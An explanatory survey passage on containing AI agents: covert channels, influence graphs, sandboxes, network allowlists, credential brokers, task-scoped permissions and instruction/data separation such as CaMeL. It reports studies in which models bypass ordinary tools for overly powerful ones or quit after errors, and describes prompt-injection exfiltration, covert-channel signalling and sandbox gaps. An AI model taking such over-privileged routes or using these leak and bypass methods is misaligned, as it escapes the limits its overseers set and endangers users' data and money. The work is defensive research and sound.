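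*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects instead that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers work with particular ones, which they can write to be easy to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to pre-empt this objection by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its own. CSER answers that engineers could build it not to do this.

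This is a good answer to the claim of mathematical impossibility, but it gives little reassurance about current agents. Many of them routinely write and run programs, and nobody wrote the underlying models line by line so that they could be analysed. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. The argument from refusal by default seems stronger, because it doesn't require anyone to analyse the model.

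Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might work, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero. If a conservative bound is correct, the guard errs only by refusing some harmless actions and permits no seriously harmful ones, but whether the bound is correct remains a question.

### Leaks that use no permission

All the bounds so far count only effects that travel along permissions. Miller and Shapiro state that they leave out other effects. Lampson had already shown how much that might omit in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups.

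Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service can leave data for its owner to collect. Some of these are hard to recognise as storage. For example, many systems stop a program from opening a file while another program has it open, and the service can use this to send a message without writing anything. It opens a certain file to signal a one and leaves it closed to signal a zero, while an accomplice keeps trying to open the same file and notes whether it gets an error. Two more files, used in the same way, signal that a bit is ready and that it has arrived.

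Legitimate channels carry information that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. A service could hide data in the amount it charges. Lampson thought a strict format for bills could limit the hidden data to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a service can change how fast the whole machine runs by alternating between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on that machine can measure the change. The signal will be noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can get a message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

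Covert channels may be slow, but some secrets are short enough to leak quickly anyway. At one bit a second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, while a one-gigabyte customer database would take about 250 years. Limiting the speed of a covert channel therefore protects large collections of data much better than it protects keys and passwords.

Total isolation, in which the service never calls any other program, would prevent all these leaks. Lampson considered it impractical, since even sharing the processor involves the machine's supervisor program. A less drastic rule would confine every program the service calls, unless the customer trusts that program not to leak. For the remaining channels, the customer could fix in advance what goes into them, for instance by setting the bill himself. The supervisor would then have to hide the service's real behaviour,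 perhaps by slowing it down or adding pointless disk activity. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage should instead limit how much the channels can carry.

Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so looking for bugs isn't enough.

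This matters for the second condition because *R*(*P*) includes everything a system can bring about by any route, while a bound calculated from the matrix covers only the routes in the matrix. Suppose the company removes every arrow between the drafter and the approver but runs both on one machine. The drafter could still send the approver a message by varying the machine's load. If the message is a credential, the approver gains a permission that is not in the matrix. Both agents would have to cooperate, but the sufficiency claim has to hold even if they do.

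The cap on payments is less vulnerable to covert channels. Secret messages between the agents don't affect the program that enforces the cap, so the agents still can't release more than €5,000 a day. Covert channels therefore weaken a limit on actions at a well-guarded exit much less than they weaken a limit on who can learn a secret. A company that mainly fears theft may be able to meet the second condition, while one that mainly fears the loss of a short secret may have to keep it off any machine that a capable agent uses.

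### When many agents combine

A large company might have hundreds of agents, with too many chains to trace by hand. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes a way to automate the search. Like the calculation for the invoice reader, the search begins with pairs of agents in which one can write something that the other reads. It also counts any two agents that can message each other, and treats the influence as running both ways, because even the reply to a delegated task can contain a prompt injection.

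Unlike the simple calculation, this one then discards the arrows that seem minor. Each pair of agents gets an "influence potential", the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. For agents that exchange messages, the comparison covers all their permissions. The distance depends on where the two resources sit in the company's hierarchy. If their smallest shared unit is *D* levels below the top, the distance is 2^−(2*D*+1), multiplied by a factor between one and two for sensitivity. Before that factor is applied, the distance is 1/2 for resources that share only the company itself, 1/8 for resources in the same top-level division, and 1/32 if the smallest shared unit is one level further down. An arrow stays in the graph only if its influence potential reaches a threshold that the company sets.

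An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permissions and those of every agent it can reach along the graph's remaining arrows. A system passes if no agent's effective autonomy spans more than a fixed distance, the company has approved every arrow, and the graph contains no pattern that could allow collusion. One such pattern occurs when an agent can influence the agent that approves its access.

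In one such pair from the paper's worked example, one agent asks for something to be released and supplies the evidence, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides. Each agent's permissions, including those it can reach through the other, span a distance of about 0.22, well below the example's limit of 0.5. A review of each agent separately would find nothing wrong, but the method flags the pair because the agent that requests the release also supplies the evidence for it.

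With the same settings, the method would miss the false invoice. The ledger is the only thing the reader writes and the drafter reads, and the distance from a resource to itself is zero, so the graph would contain no arrow from the reader to the drafter. If the ledger and the payment service belong to different branches of the finance department, the influence potential from the reader to the approver is about 0.055, a quarter of the example's threshold, so that arrow would be missing too. The method is designed to find influence between distant parts of an organisation and leaves local interactions to ordinary controls. Setting the threshold to zero would restore both arrows, but in a company with many shared files it would probably also connect most agents to most others, and the answer would again be "maybe" almost everywhere.

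The graph is also static, so it doesn't represent time, the stage a task has reached, conditional approvals, or delays in revoking permissions. The paper acknowledges that it may overestimate or underestimate risk as a result. An overestimate causes some inconvenience, but if the graph underestimates risk, its result isn't an upper bound. For example, if a revoked credential keeps working for another hour, a graph drawn just after the revocation will omit an arrow that the agent can still use.

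A chain of arrows doesn't show that any one piece of information could travel the whole way, because each link may rest on a different shared resource. The distance also doesn't reflect how serious an action is, so reading a record and deleting it count the same. The sensitivity labels cover secrecy and data integrity but not financial loss or physical safety, so an €80 payment and an €80,000 one look the same in the graph.

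An ordinary computer could probably handle the calculation. By the paper's formula, checking a thousand agents with a hundred permissions each would take about ten billion comparisons. People have the harder job of describing the company's hierarchy, specifying which approvals unlock which resources, and deciding which areas must stay separate. The agents' part of the calculation has to be repeated whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change, which may happen several times during a single task if an agent can start other agents.

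## How are today's agents kept from files, networks and credentials?

All these calculations assume that an agent has only the permissions in its row of the matrix. This is fairly easy to arrange for the payment drafter, because it only submits requests that the payment service checks. A coding agent is much harder to confine because it writes and runs programs, often on a developer's laptop, and by default those programs have all the developer's permissions. According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I. Agents* (2026), Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), thinks an agent should have at most the permissions of the employee it works for, and often fewer.

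Engineers put the main limits in a layer beneath the agent, where they also apply to any program the agent starts. Checking commands in the agent's runtime is not enough, because the runtime can check only the command that the model requests. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once this command starts another program, the runtime can neither monitor nor control what the second program does. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to call a restricted one. Developers could also approve every command themselves, but Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls this "a terrible way to work" because it is slow and people soon start approving everything.

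### Limits in the operating system

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which makes the kernel a natural place to enforce limits. In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel applies a set of limits to one program and to every program descended from it. Any code the agent writes and runs still has to go through the same kernel. Macs have a facility for this called Seatbelt, and Linux has several, including Landlock. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes a free tool that uses both and whose limits last until the confined program ends.

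The trusted base of such a sandbox is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the restrictions to hold. It includes the kernel and the software that sets the limits before the agent's command starts. The main attraction of the method is that the agent and its model are outside the trusted base.

Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI built one. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that controlled file access well but network access poorly. To control file access, OpenAI created an artificial identity, not tied to any person, and gave it permission to write in the project folder. Windows then checked every write against both the developer's permissions and those of a short list of identities that included the artificial one, so a command could change the project but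 not the rest of the developer's files.

The first version tried to block network access by changing the settings that control where programs send web traffic, so that it went to an address where nothing would answer. Most ordinary tools failed to connect. But a program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly, and Wiesen notes that plenty of harmless software would have done so. OpenAI wanted to use the Windows firewall, but couldn't write a rule that applied to the agent's commands but not to the developer. The final version creates separate user accounts for the agent's commands, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. This requires an administrator's approval at setup and two extra programs.

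Both versions would have passed a casual test, since common tools couldn't get online under either. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder recommends a scale from 0 to 4 that separates such cases. A limit that a program can ignore scores 1, while one that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3. Only the second kind can support the claim that restricting access is sufficient, because that claim has to hold for an agent that tries to get out.

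### What the Codex sandbox allows

In November 2026, OpenAI explained its choice of limits in OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. These are the defaults for a project whose history the developer records with Git, a program that tracks changes to files:

| | Default | Reason | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Commands can change files in the project folder, except Git's internal files and Codex's settings | Codex can edit code without asking each time, but can't directly change its own settings or the scripts that Git runs automatically | Everything else in the folder is open to change |
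| Reading | Commands can read most of what the developer can read | Programming tools rely on files all over the machine | Some of those files may contain passwords or keys |
| Network | Commands have no access | A command can't upload what it has read | A command can't download software that the project needs |

The risk from Codex's default read access depends on whether the network is on. Codex may be able to read a key in a forgotten settings file, but with the network off, no command can upload it directly. If the developer turns the network on to install something and leaves it on, the same read access becomes much more dangerous. The developer can reduce the danger by marking certain files as unreadable. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Permissions*, a specific entry overrides a general one, and a denial takes precedence when two equally specific entries conflict.

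When a task needs more than the sandbox allows, Codex needs approval, normally from the developer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an option to send the request to a second agent instead, which checks for signs of data theft, destructive actions and attempts to weaken security. If this reviewer fails or times out, the action doesn't go ahead. The option saves the developer from constant interruptions, but what gets past the sandbox can then once again depend on a model's judgment. Willison thinks such checks appear to work well, but he wants a sandbox that doesn't depend on them.

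OpenAI accepts that harmful actions remain possible inside the sandbox even when it works perfectly, because software outside may rely on what the agent produced inside. If one of the developer's other programs acts on a file that Codex has altered, that program does so with the developer's full permissions, even though no command from Codex has broken a rule. The invoice reader similarly caused an €80,000 payment by writing something that other agents acted on. In the terms of the earlier calculation, there is an arrow from Codex to every program that relies on the project folder.

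The exceptions for Git's scripts and Codex's settings remove some of the most dangerous write permissions. NVIDIA recommends a stricter rule, that an agent should never be able to change configuration files for itself or similar tools, even with the user's approval. But these are exceptions to a general permission to write, so an agent can still change any dangerous file the designers overlooked. Denying writes by default would avoid this problem, but a coding agent has to write to the project to do its job. OpenAI therefore relies on training and alignment to influence how the model uses the access it has.

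### Virtual machines

An ordinary operating-system sandbox shares a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let the agent out. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer in software, with its own kernel and files, so code that takes over this inner kernel controls only the imitation. The program that runs the virtual machine enforces the separation and becomes part of the trusted base, along with the processor and any software that passes files or messages in or out. NVIDIA recommends separate kernels but doesn't list them among its mandatory controls.

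Willison runs the agent outside the virtual machine and has it send each command inside. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares and approved sites on the network. Because the agent's program is outside, the commands can't modify it, and the boundary is easier to inspect. Willison particularly wants to protect people who use small, cheap models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

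OpenAI chose not to use virtual machines for Codex on developers' own computers, because many developers have customized their laptops over years and reproducing that setup elsewhere takes work. Wiesen rejected the disposable virtual machine that comes with some editions of Windows, partly because Codex has to work with the developer's own files and tools, and partly because the Home edition doesn't include it. Avoiding virtual machines looks reasonable for a product that many people will install on ordinary laptops, but it means that the restrictions on Codex depend on the security of the whole operating system kernel.

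A virtual machine wouldn't remove the risk that OpenAI describes, because the agent's work still has to leave the machine. In Willison's design, it leaves through the shared folder. If software on the laptop trusts the files in that folder, running the agent under a separate kernel does little to reduce the risk.

### Network allowlists

An agent that has to download software or call an online service needs some network access. The usual solution is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. The sandbox blocks every route to the network except through a proxy, a program that relays other programs' traffic. The proxy forwards requests to listed destinations and refuses all others.

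This works only if both parts are in place. In Codex, a user can allow network access without switching on the proxy, and OpenAI warns that commands can then connect to anything. When the proxy is on, it refuses connections by default, so commands can't reach any outside site if its list of allowed sites is empty.

Allowlists usually contain names, such as "example.com", but computers connect to numerical addresses. Someone who controls a name can point it to a harmless address when the proxy checks it and to a machine inside the company's network a moment later. Codex looks up each name first and blocks any that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. Looking up a name can also leak information, as in the attack that hid secret keys in the name given to the `ping` command. NVIDIA therefore recommends sending all lookups to a few trusted servers.

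The services on the allowlist matter as much as the proxy. GitLab, which stores and tests other companies' software, warns that every service on an allowlist adds to an agent's reach, because an agent that takes over the service can also use its connections. OpenAI's agents got out this way in 2026, through a shared package service. A list with one entry may therefore permit much more than it appears to, and the trusted base has to include every listed service that can connect elsewhere.

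A proxy can also examine what a request would do. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows one that forwards requests to fetch information and blocks the kinds that normally change something. An agent's network access can also change during a job. It might have access to two software libraries while it gathers what it needs, then lose all network access before it starts work. This shortens the time in which a mistake or an attack could send data out, but anything harmful that arrived in the first stage remains in the second.

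### Keeping the secret outside

The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to put it in a file or setting that the agent can read, but then every program the agent runs can read it too. If the credential leaks, a thief can use it from anywhere until someone cancels it. Cloudflare discusses instead giving the agent a proof of identity, which the agent exchanges for a credential that expires quickly. This limits the damage if the credential is stolen, but many services don't support it.

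A credential broker keeps the real secret outside the sandbox altogether. In the version that Help Net Security describes for Nono, a request goes through these steps:

1. The agent's tool sends a request containing a false credential, which works nowhere else.
2. A proxy outside the sandbox receives the request.
3. The proxy fetches the real credential from secure storage and adds it, but only if the request is going to an approved service.
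4. The service sees a valid credential and carries out the request.

The agent does its work without ever holding the secret, which matters more than where the secret is stored at other times. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that a secret from a well-protected store is exposed again as soon as someone copies it into the agent's environment. In OpenAI's own arrangement, one key has to stay in that environment, where the agent's code can read it, so OpenAI limits the key to connecting the environment to its service. According to OpenAI's guide to approvals, when Codex runs on OpenAI's computers, secrets are available while the system installs software and are removed before the agent starts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents similarly keeps credentials away from the place where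 model-written code runs.

Brokers protect credentials well against covert channels, since an agent can't leak a key it never had. But the broker becomes part of the trusted base, and a flaw in it could expose every secret it holds. Cloudflare runs its proxy on the same machine as the sandbox for speed, so the separation between them still depends on the software and hardware they share.

A broker prevents the agent from copying a credential but not from using it. If the payment drafter worked through a broker, it couldn't pass the payment service's key to a criminal, and the company could revoke its access at any time. Until the company did so, the drafter could still create as many fraudulent drafts as the payment service would accept.

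### Rules that take past actions into account

Some actions are harmful only in combination. An agent may have good reasons to both read customer records and send web requests, but a company may not want it to send anything after reading the records. The access matrix can't express this rule, because each cell either allows or forbids an action. The company would have to forbid one of the two actions completely.

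Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026 as a preview for Macs, can apply such a rule. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it uses Seatbelt to close off every route except four checkpoints, one each for operating system commands, Python programs, other tools and network traffic. All four record events in the same history. When the agent tries to send a web request, the network checkpoint consults the rules and the history, and blocks the request if the agent has already read from the customer folder, whether through a command or a Python program.

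The permissions in a cell of the matrix now depend on the history *h*, so *A*(*s*, *r*) becomes *A*(*s*, *r*, *h*). The payment agents' €5,000 daily cap already depended on history, since the program enforcing it has to track how much has been paid out that day. Strands Box can set a similar cap, and it can also let an agent publish code only after the code has passed its tests.

Marc Brooker, the AWS engineer who wrote the company's post on the design, had earlier made the general case in *Agent Safety is a Box* for strict limits outside the agent. He imagines an agent that gives customers refunds. If the rules allow one refund per order, for no more than the customer paid, the company can work out the most it could lose, whatever the agent has read or been told. His sample policy is weaker because it only requires each refund to be below 500. On its own, it would allow any number of refunds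 of 499. A limit on each request caps the total loss only if the number of requests is also limited.

These richer rules require more code. An ordinary sandbox relies mostly on the kernel, which the company had to trust anyway. Strands Box also relies on two interpreters (programs that read and carry out code), the software that intercepts messages, the engine that applies the rules, and the shared history. Help Net Security quotes Brooker as acknowledging that more code means more opportunity for bugs, and that here "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS wrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents some common kinds of error, and has tested it heavily.

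The rules also don't cover anything that bypasses the checkpoints. A user can give the agent direct access to a folder. The operating system enforces that access by itself, so reading a file there leaves no trace in the history. If the folder contains the customer records, the agent can read them without attacking anything and without triggering the rule against sending web requests afterwards.

Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes another AWS project, in which agents write their programs in a small language that has no built-in access to the computer. Every file or network operation has to go through functions that check the policy first. Where possible, these functions work with a file that is already open rather than looking it up again by name, so nobody can substitute a different file after the check. This gives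 precise control over each action, but the agent can't use the wide range of existing software that makes Codex useful.

It is hard to say in general how large a trusted base should be. A simple sandbox has fewer places for bugs, but its rules may be too crude to prevent the harm the company fears. A complicated one can have the right rules but fail to enforce them. For a spending limit, the small program at the payment service seems better than either, because it is short enough for people to check thoroughly.

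The company must also trust whoever supplies its computers, agent software and security controls. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that customers who get all three from one provider still need ways to test whether the controls work. She added that large companies will have agents on several providers' systems, and that nobody has fully worked out how to govern them together.

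### When the sandbox is missing

If a sandbox fails to start, the agent may run without it. GitLab's platform runs agents in a sandbox that limits which sites they can contact and which files they can change. The sandbox works only if its software is installed, the job runs on the right kind of machine and the job has permission to create isolated environments. If any of these conditions is not met, the agent runs without the limits. The system logs a warning, but the job can still finish normally, so a team that checks only the results would not notice the problem.

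People are unlikely to complain about a missing sandbox, just as with an unneeded permission. For sandboxes, refusal by default means not running an agent until its sandbox is working.

In version 19.6, GitLab added a setting that makes a job fail if its sandbox can't start, and individual projects can't override it. But the check looks for the sandbox program on the system where the job runs, and a project that supplies its own system also supplies its own copy of that program. GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation in those cases. A project can also list commands to run during preparation. According to GitLab's Japanese guide, these commands run before the sandbox applies and can see the user's credentials. Anyone who can change the list can influence what runs with other people's credentials, so GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to it.

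The English guide shows users how to run a test job that reports what it could reach. The report is better evidence than the settings page because the job tests the limits actually in force, but a test can cover only the routes its author thought of.

### What the layers leave to the agent

Suppose a developer combines all of these. Her agent's commands run in a virtual machine that shares one folder with her laptop, an allowlist permits one outside service, and a broker holds the key to that service. If the trusted base works, the agent can't change her other files, connect directly to any other site or copy the key. This holds whether the agent is honest, is confused or has fallen for a prompt injection, so she can rely on it without knowing anything about the model's motives.

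The agent still decides what to write in the folder and what to request from the service. It might leave a subtle fault in a program that handles customers' money, and every layer would let the fault through like any other edit. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output and makes them the user's responsibility. A user can take on that responsibility for a few lines of code, but probably not for the thousands an agent may write in a day.

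Brooker's refunds are easier to control because the harm is a sum of money, which a program can compare with a limit. Nobody has a comparable test for whether software is safe to use. When an agent writes software, the developer has to inspect it before anyone relies on it, keep it away from anything that could do serious harm, or trust the agent to have done the work honestly and well.

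## Can an agent be given only the access each task needs?

The layers around an agent enforce the permissions someone has chosen for it. Choosing them was easy for the payment drafter, but a general assistant might summarise a report and then repair a program. Permissions broad enough for everything it might do are far too broad for any one task.

The fourth condition for the sufficiency claim is that restricted agents still have enough access to do useful work. Companies can meet this condition today for narrow, repetitive jobs. For open-ended work, the methods researchers have measured so far either leave agents with permissions they don't need or block a noticeable share of legitimate tasks.

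### Why the right permissions are hard to name

An agent works out its steps as it goes, so it has no fixed code that a reviewer can compare with its permissions, as a phone app does. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on GitLab issue 745 saying that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue's page and write in the comment box, and block everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy without knowing the request, and few users could write it themselves.

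Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs write access. The system could erase the conversation and work out new permissions from the new request alone, which is safe but loses useful context. It could also keep the conversation, but that now includes text strangers wrote on the page, which could influence the new permissions.

If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good assistant would read both. But then text on a web page has changed what the agent does, which is also how prompt injection works. Christodorescu and colleagues think the two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. Current agents can't reliably tell where an instruction came from.

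In practice, many users give agents broad access and hope nothing goes wrong. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects. One common type of credential gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every project the user can open. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools. In an attack that security researchers reported in 2025, an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A credential limited to reading one project would have prevented this, but it would be too narrow if the user next wanted the agent to repair that project's code or work on a different project.

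### Asking the user each time

An agent could instead start with few permissions and ask the user to approve each new one. But Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa.

Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so the 93 percent approval rate doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them. If users approve harmful requests at the same rate as all others, they block only 7 in every 100 harmful ones. If they read each prompt carefully, they might block nearly all of the harmful ones, and the overall approval rate could still be 93 percent. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with harmless ones, then record how many of each people approve and how long they take. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a study of this kind.

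A careful reader can still make a bad decision if the agent wrote the explanation for a permission request, because a prompt injection may control what the agent writes. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa want the program that issues permissions to write the explanation instead, using facts such as the original task and what the agent has already read. They also suggest combining requests. In one example, an agent meant to summarise public issues asks for access to 22 private projects. A user might approve 22 separate prompts out of habit, but a single prompt listing all 22 would look odd.

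### Working out permissions from the task

Software could also choose the permissions by reading the task before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a system that grants a permission only if the user's department is allowed to have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and it doesn't complete a forbidden combination of permissions. The classifier, a small language model called RoBERTa-large, sees only the task description, so the agent can't get more permissions by arguing for them, however persuasive it becomes.

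The test used 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the smallest set of permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission had a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. The departmental limits alone removed 27.9 percent of the total weight held by an agent with all 15 permissions, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 percent.

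Even an agent with no permissions at all would score 100 percent on this measure, because it also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removes. In the same test, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Someone who gave such an agent ten tasks a day could expect two or three to stall.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two requirements for practical use. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks should lack a needed permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needs, should average at least 0.90. No setting met both. The table shows three settings for RoBERTa-large and for Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples. These results are for the classifiers alone, without the departmental limits.

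| Classifier | Setting | Tasks with every permission they need | Average weight of unneeded permissions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | strict | 73% | 0.42 | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa-large | middle | 79% | 0.53 | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa-large | loose | 84% | 0.97 | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | strict | 78% | 0.67 | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | middle | 86% | 0.91 | 0.865 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | loose | 90% | 2.88 | 0.697 |

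Moving from strict to loose lets Haiku grant all the needed permissions for 12 more tasks in every 100, but it also more than quadruples the weight of unneeded permissions.

Noyan argues that a better classifier would help little because the permissions are too coarse. A single permission to read databases, for example, covers both harmless and highly sensitive records, and it accounted for a quarter of all unneeded grants. Coarseness explains the unneeded grants better than it explains the refusals, which were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions. When Noyan simulated replacing the classifier's decisions about external email with a fixed list, the share of tasks lacking a needed permission fell from 21 to 18 percent, still well short of the standard.

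All 600 tasks were also legitimate and reasonably specific. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker could alter the task description. The classifier would probably also do poorly on a request such as "sort out the problem Maria emailed me about", because the necessary permissions depend on an email it doesn't read.

### Choosing among permitted tools

Even well-chosen permissions often leave an agent with several ways to do a job. Li and Zhao found that models tend to pick broader tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in 544 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent must change an employee's manager in a company's records, and it has six tools that can do this. Three ordinary tools follow the normal personnel process, and three more powerful ones bypass it, for instance by writing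 directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call succeeds.

Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors were the main cause. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

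Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* and found that the 30 percent figure understates the problem. The original measure doesn't count cases where an agent tries each ordinary tool once and then turns to a powerful one, even though retrying would have worked. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 chose badly in 18 percent of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87 percent.

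Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues also labeled each tool with its level of privilege. On the large model Qwen3.5-397B, this cut the rate by the original measure from 38.4 to 19.1 percent. But most of the improvement was only delay, because the model now tried all three ordinary tools before using a powerful one. When they also told it to prefer the least privilege and to retry after errors, the share of tasks it finished without any powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. A control label showing each tool's response time brought no improvement on any model, so the effect came from the information about privilege.

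An agent can cause problems by giving up after an error as well as by switching to a more powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped.

General safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from choosing needlessly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's rate of choosing needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training agents specifically to follow the principle of least privilege worked much better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27 percent. Neither study tested the newest models, though Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues used one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the labels.

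The simplest remedy would be to remove the powerful tools. In these scenarios, the agent could still finish every task, because the ordinary tools always work on a second attempt. The researchers designed them that way so they could blame the agent for a bad choice. In a real company, the direct route into the employee database probably exists because the normal process sometimes can't do what is needed. Neither study includes such a case, so they can't show how much work would stop if companies removed the tools.

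### Separating instructions from data

Much of the danger in excess permissions comes from prompt injection, so another approach is to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this by dividing the agent between two models:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program for the task.
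2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from an email or a document, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may see it, and carries the tags over to anything it calculates from that value.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy and refuses forbidden uses.

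Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague a summary of all job applicants, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address as well. The instruction may distort the summary, but it can't add another email to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the instruction.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tried this attack on a group of agents that delegate work to one another, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The attack succeeded because the coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to a second agent, whose planning model then read the attacker's text as part of the user's request. The team fixed this by sending data and instructions between agents through separate channels.

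They then tested both versions on an extension of AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks while planting malicious instructions in what they read. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately, and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

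*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a much larger drop in task completion: switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. The two results are compatible, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any policies. It seems that protecting the plan from untrusted text reduces task completion fairly little, while controlling what the agent may do with that text can reduce it a lot. Banking may be an especially hard case, because an agent can't pay an invoice without using an amount and an account number that a stranger wrote. A strict rule against using untrusted values in payments would therefore block legitimate invoices too.

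Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The other leak comes from the loop that lets CaMeL try again after a failure. Each attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, through whether the policy blocked it, so an attacker who can cause repeated attempts can collect the whole secret.

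Their own system tracks every value and has machine-checked proofs about what can leak. With its checks always on, an agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Policy checks therefore don't have to reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, as CaMeL's do, though this was a single set of tasks. The system also lets a programmer declare that an untrusted value is acceptable for a certain use. This is often necessary, but someone has to judge correctly when it is safe.

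Some useful tasks don't fit this approach. A CaMeL program can contain branches for cases the planning model expects, but nothing the agent reads can add a new step. If a user says "read issue 745 and do what it asks", the planning model can't write the program, because the steps are in text it isn't allowed to see. CaMeL also can't check whether data is true, so an agent could enter the false €80,000 invoice in the ledger while following its program exactly.

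A more basic limitation for the sufficiency claim is that CaMeL depends on a trustworthy planning model. It is designed to stop outsiders from changing the plan, but a planning model with harmful goals could write a harmful plan from the start. Only the policy checks could then block that plan, and those checks halved the amount of work completed.

### Forbidding dangerous combinations

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent may have access to private data, read untrusted content and be able to communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An instruction planted in the content can then make the agent send the data to an attacker, as happened in the GitHub attack. Meta's "Rule of Two" would allow an agent at most two of these permissions in one session, and it counts the power to change things as a form of outside communication.

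The rule is easy to state, but it restricts a lot of ordinary work. Even the invoice reader arguably breaks it, since supplier mail is both confidential and untrusted, and adding a ledger entry changes the company's records. Whether a task breaks the rule also depends on how someone labels each resource. If they wrongly label a tool as having no outside channel, the forbidden combination would look safe.

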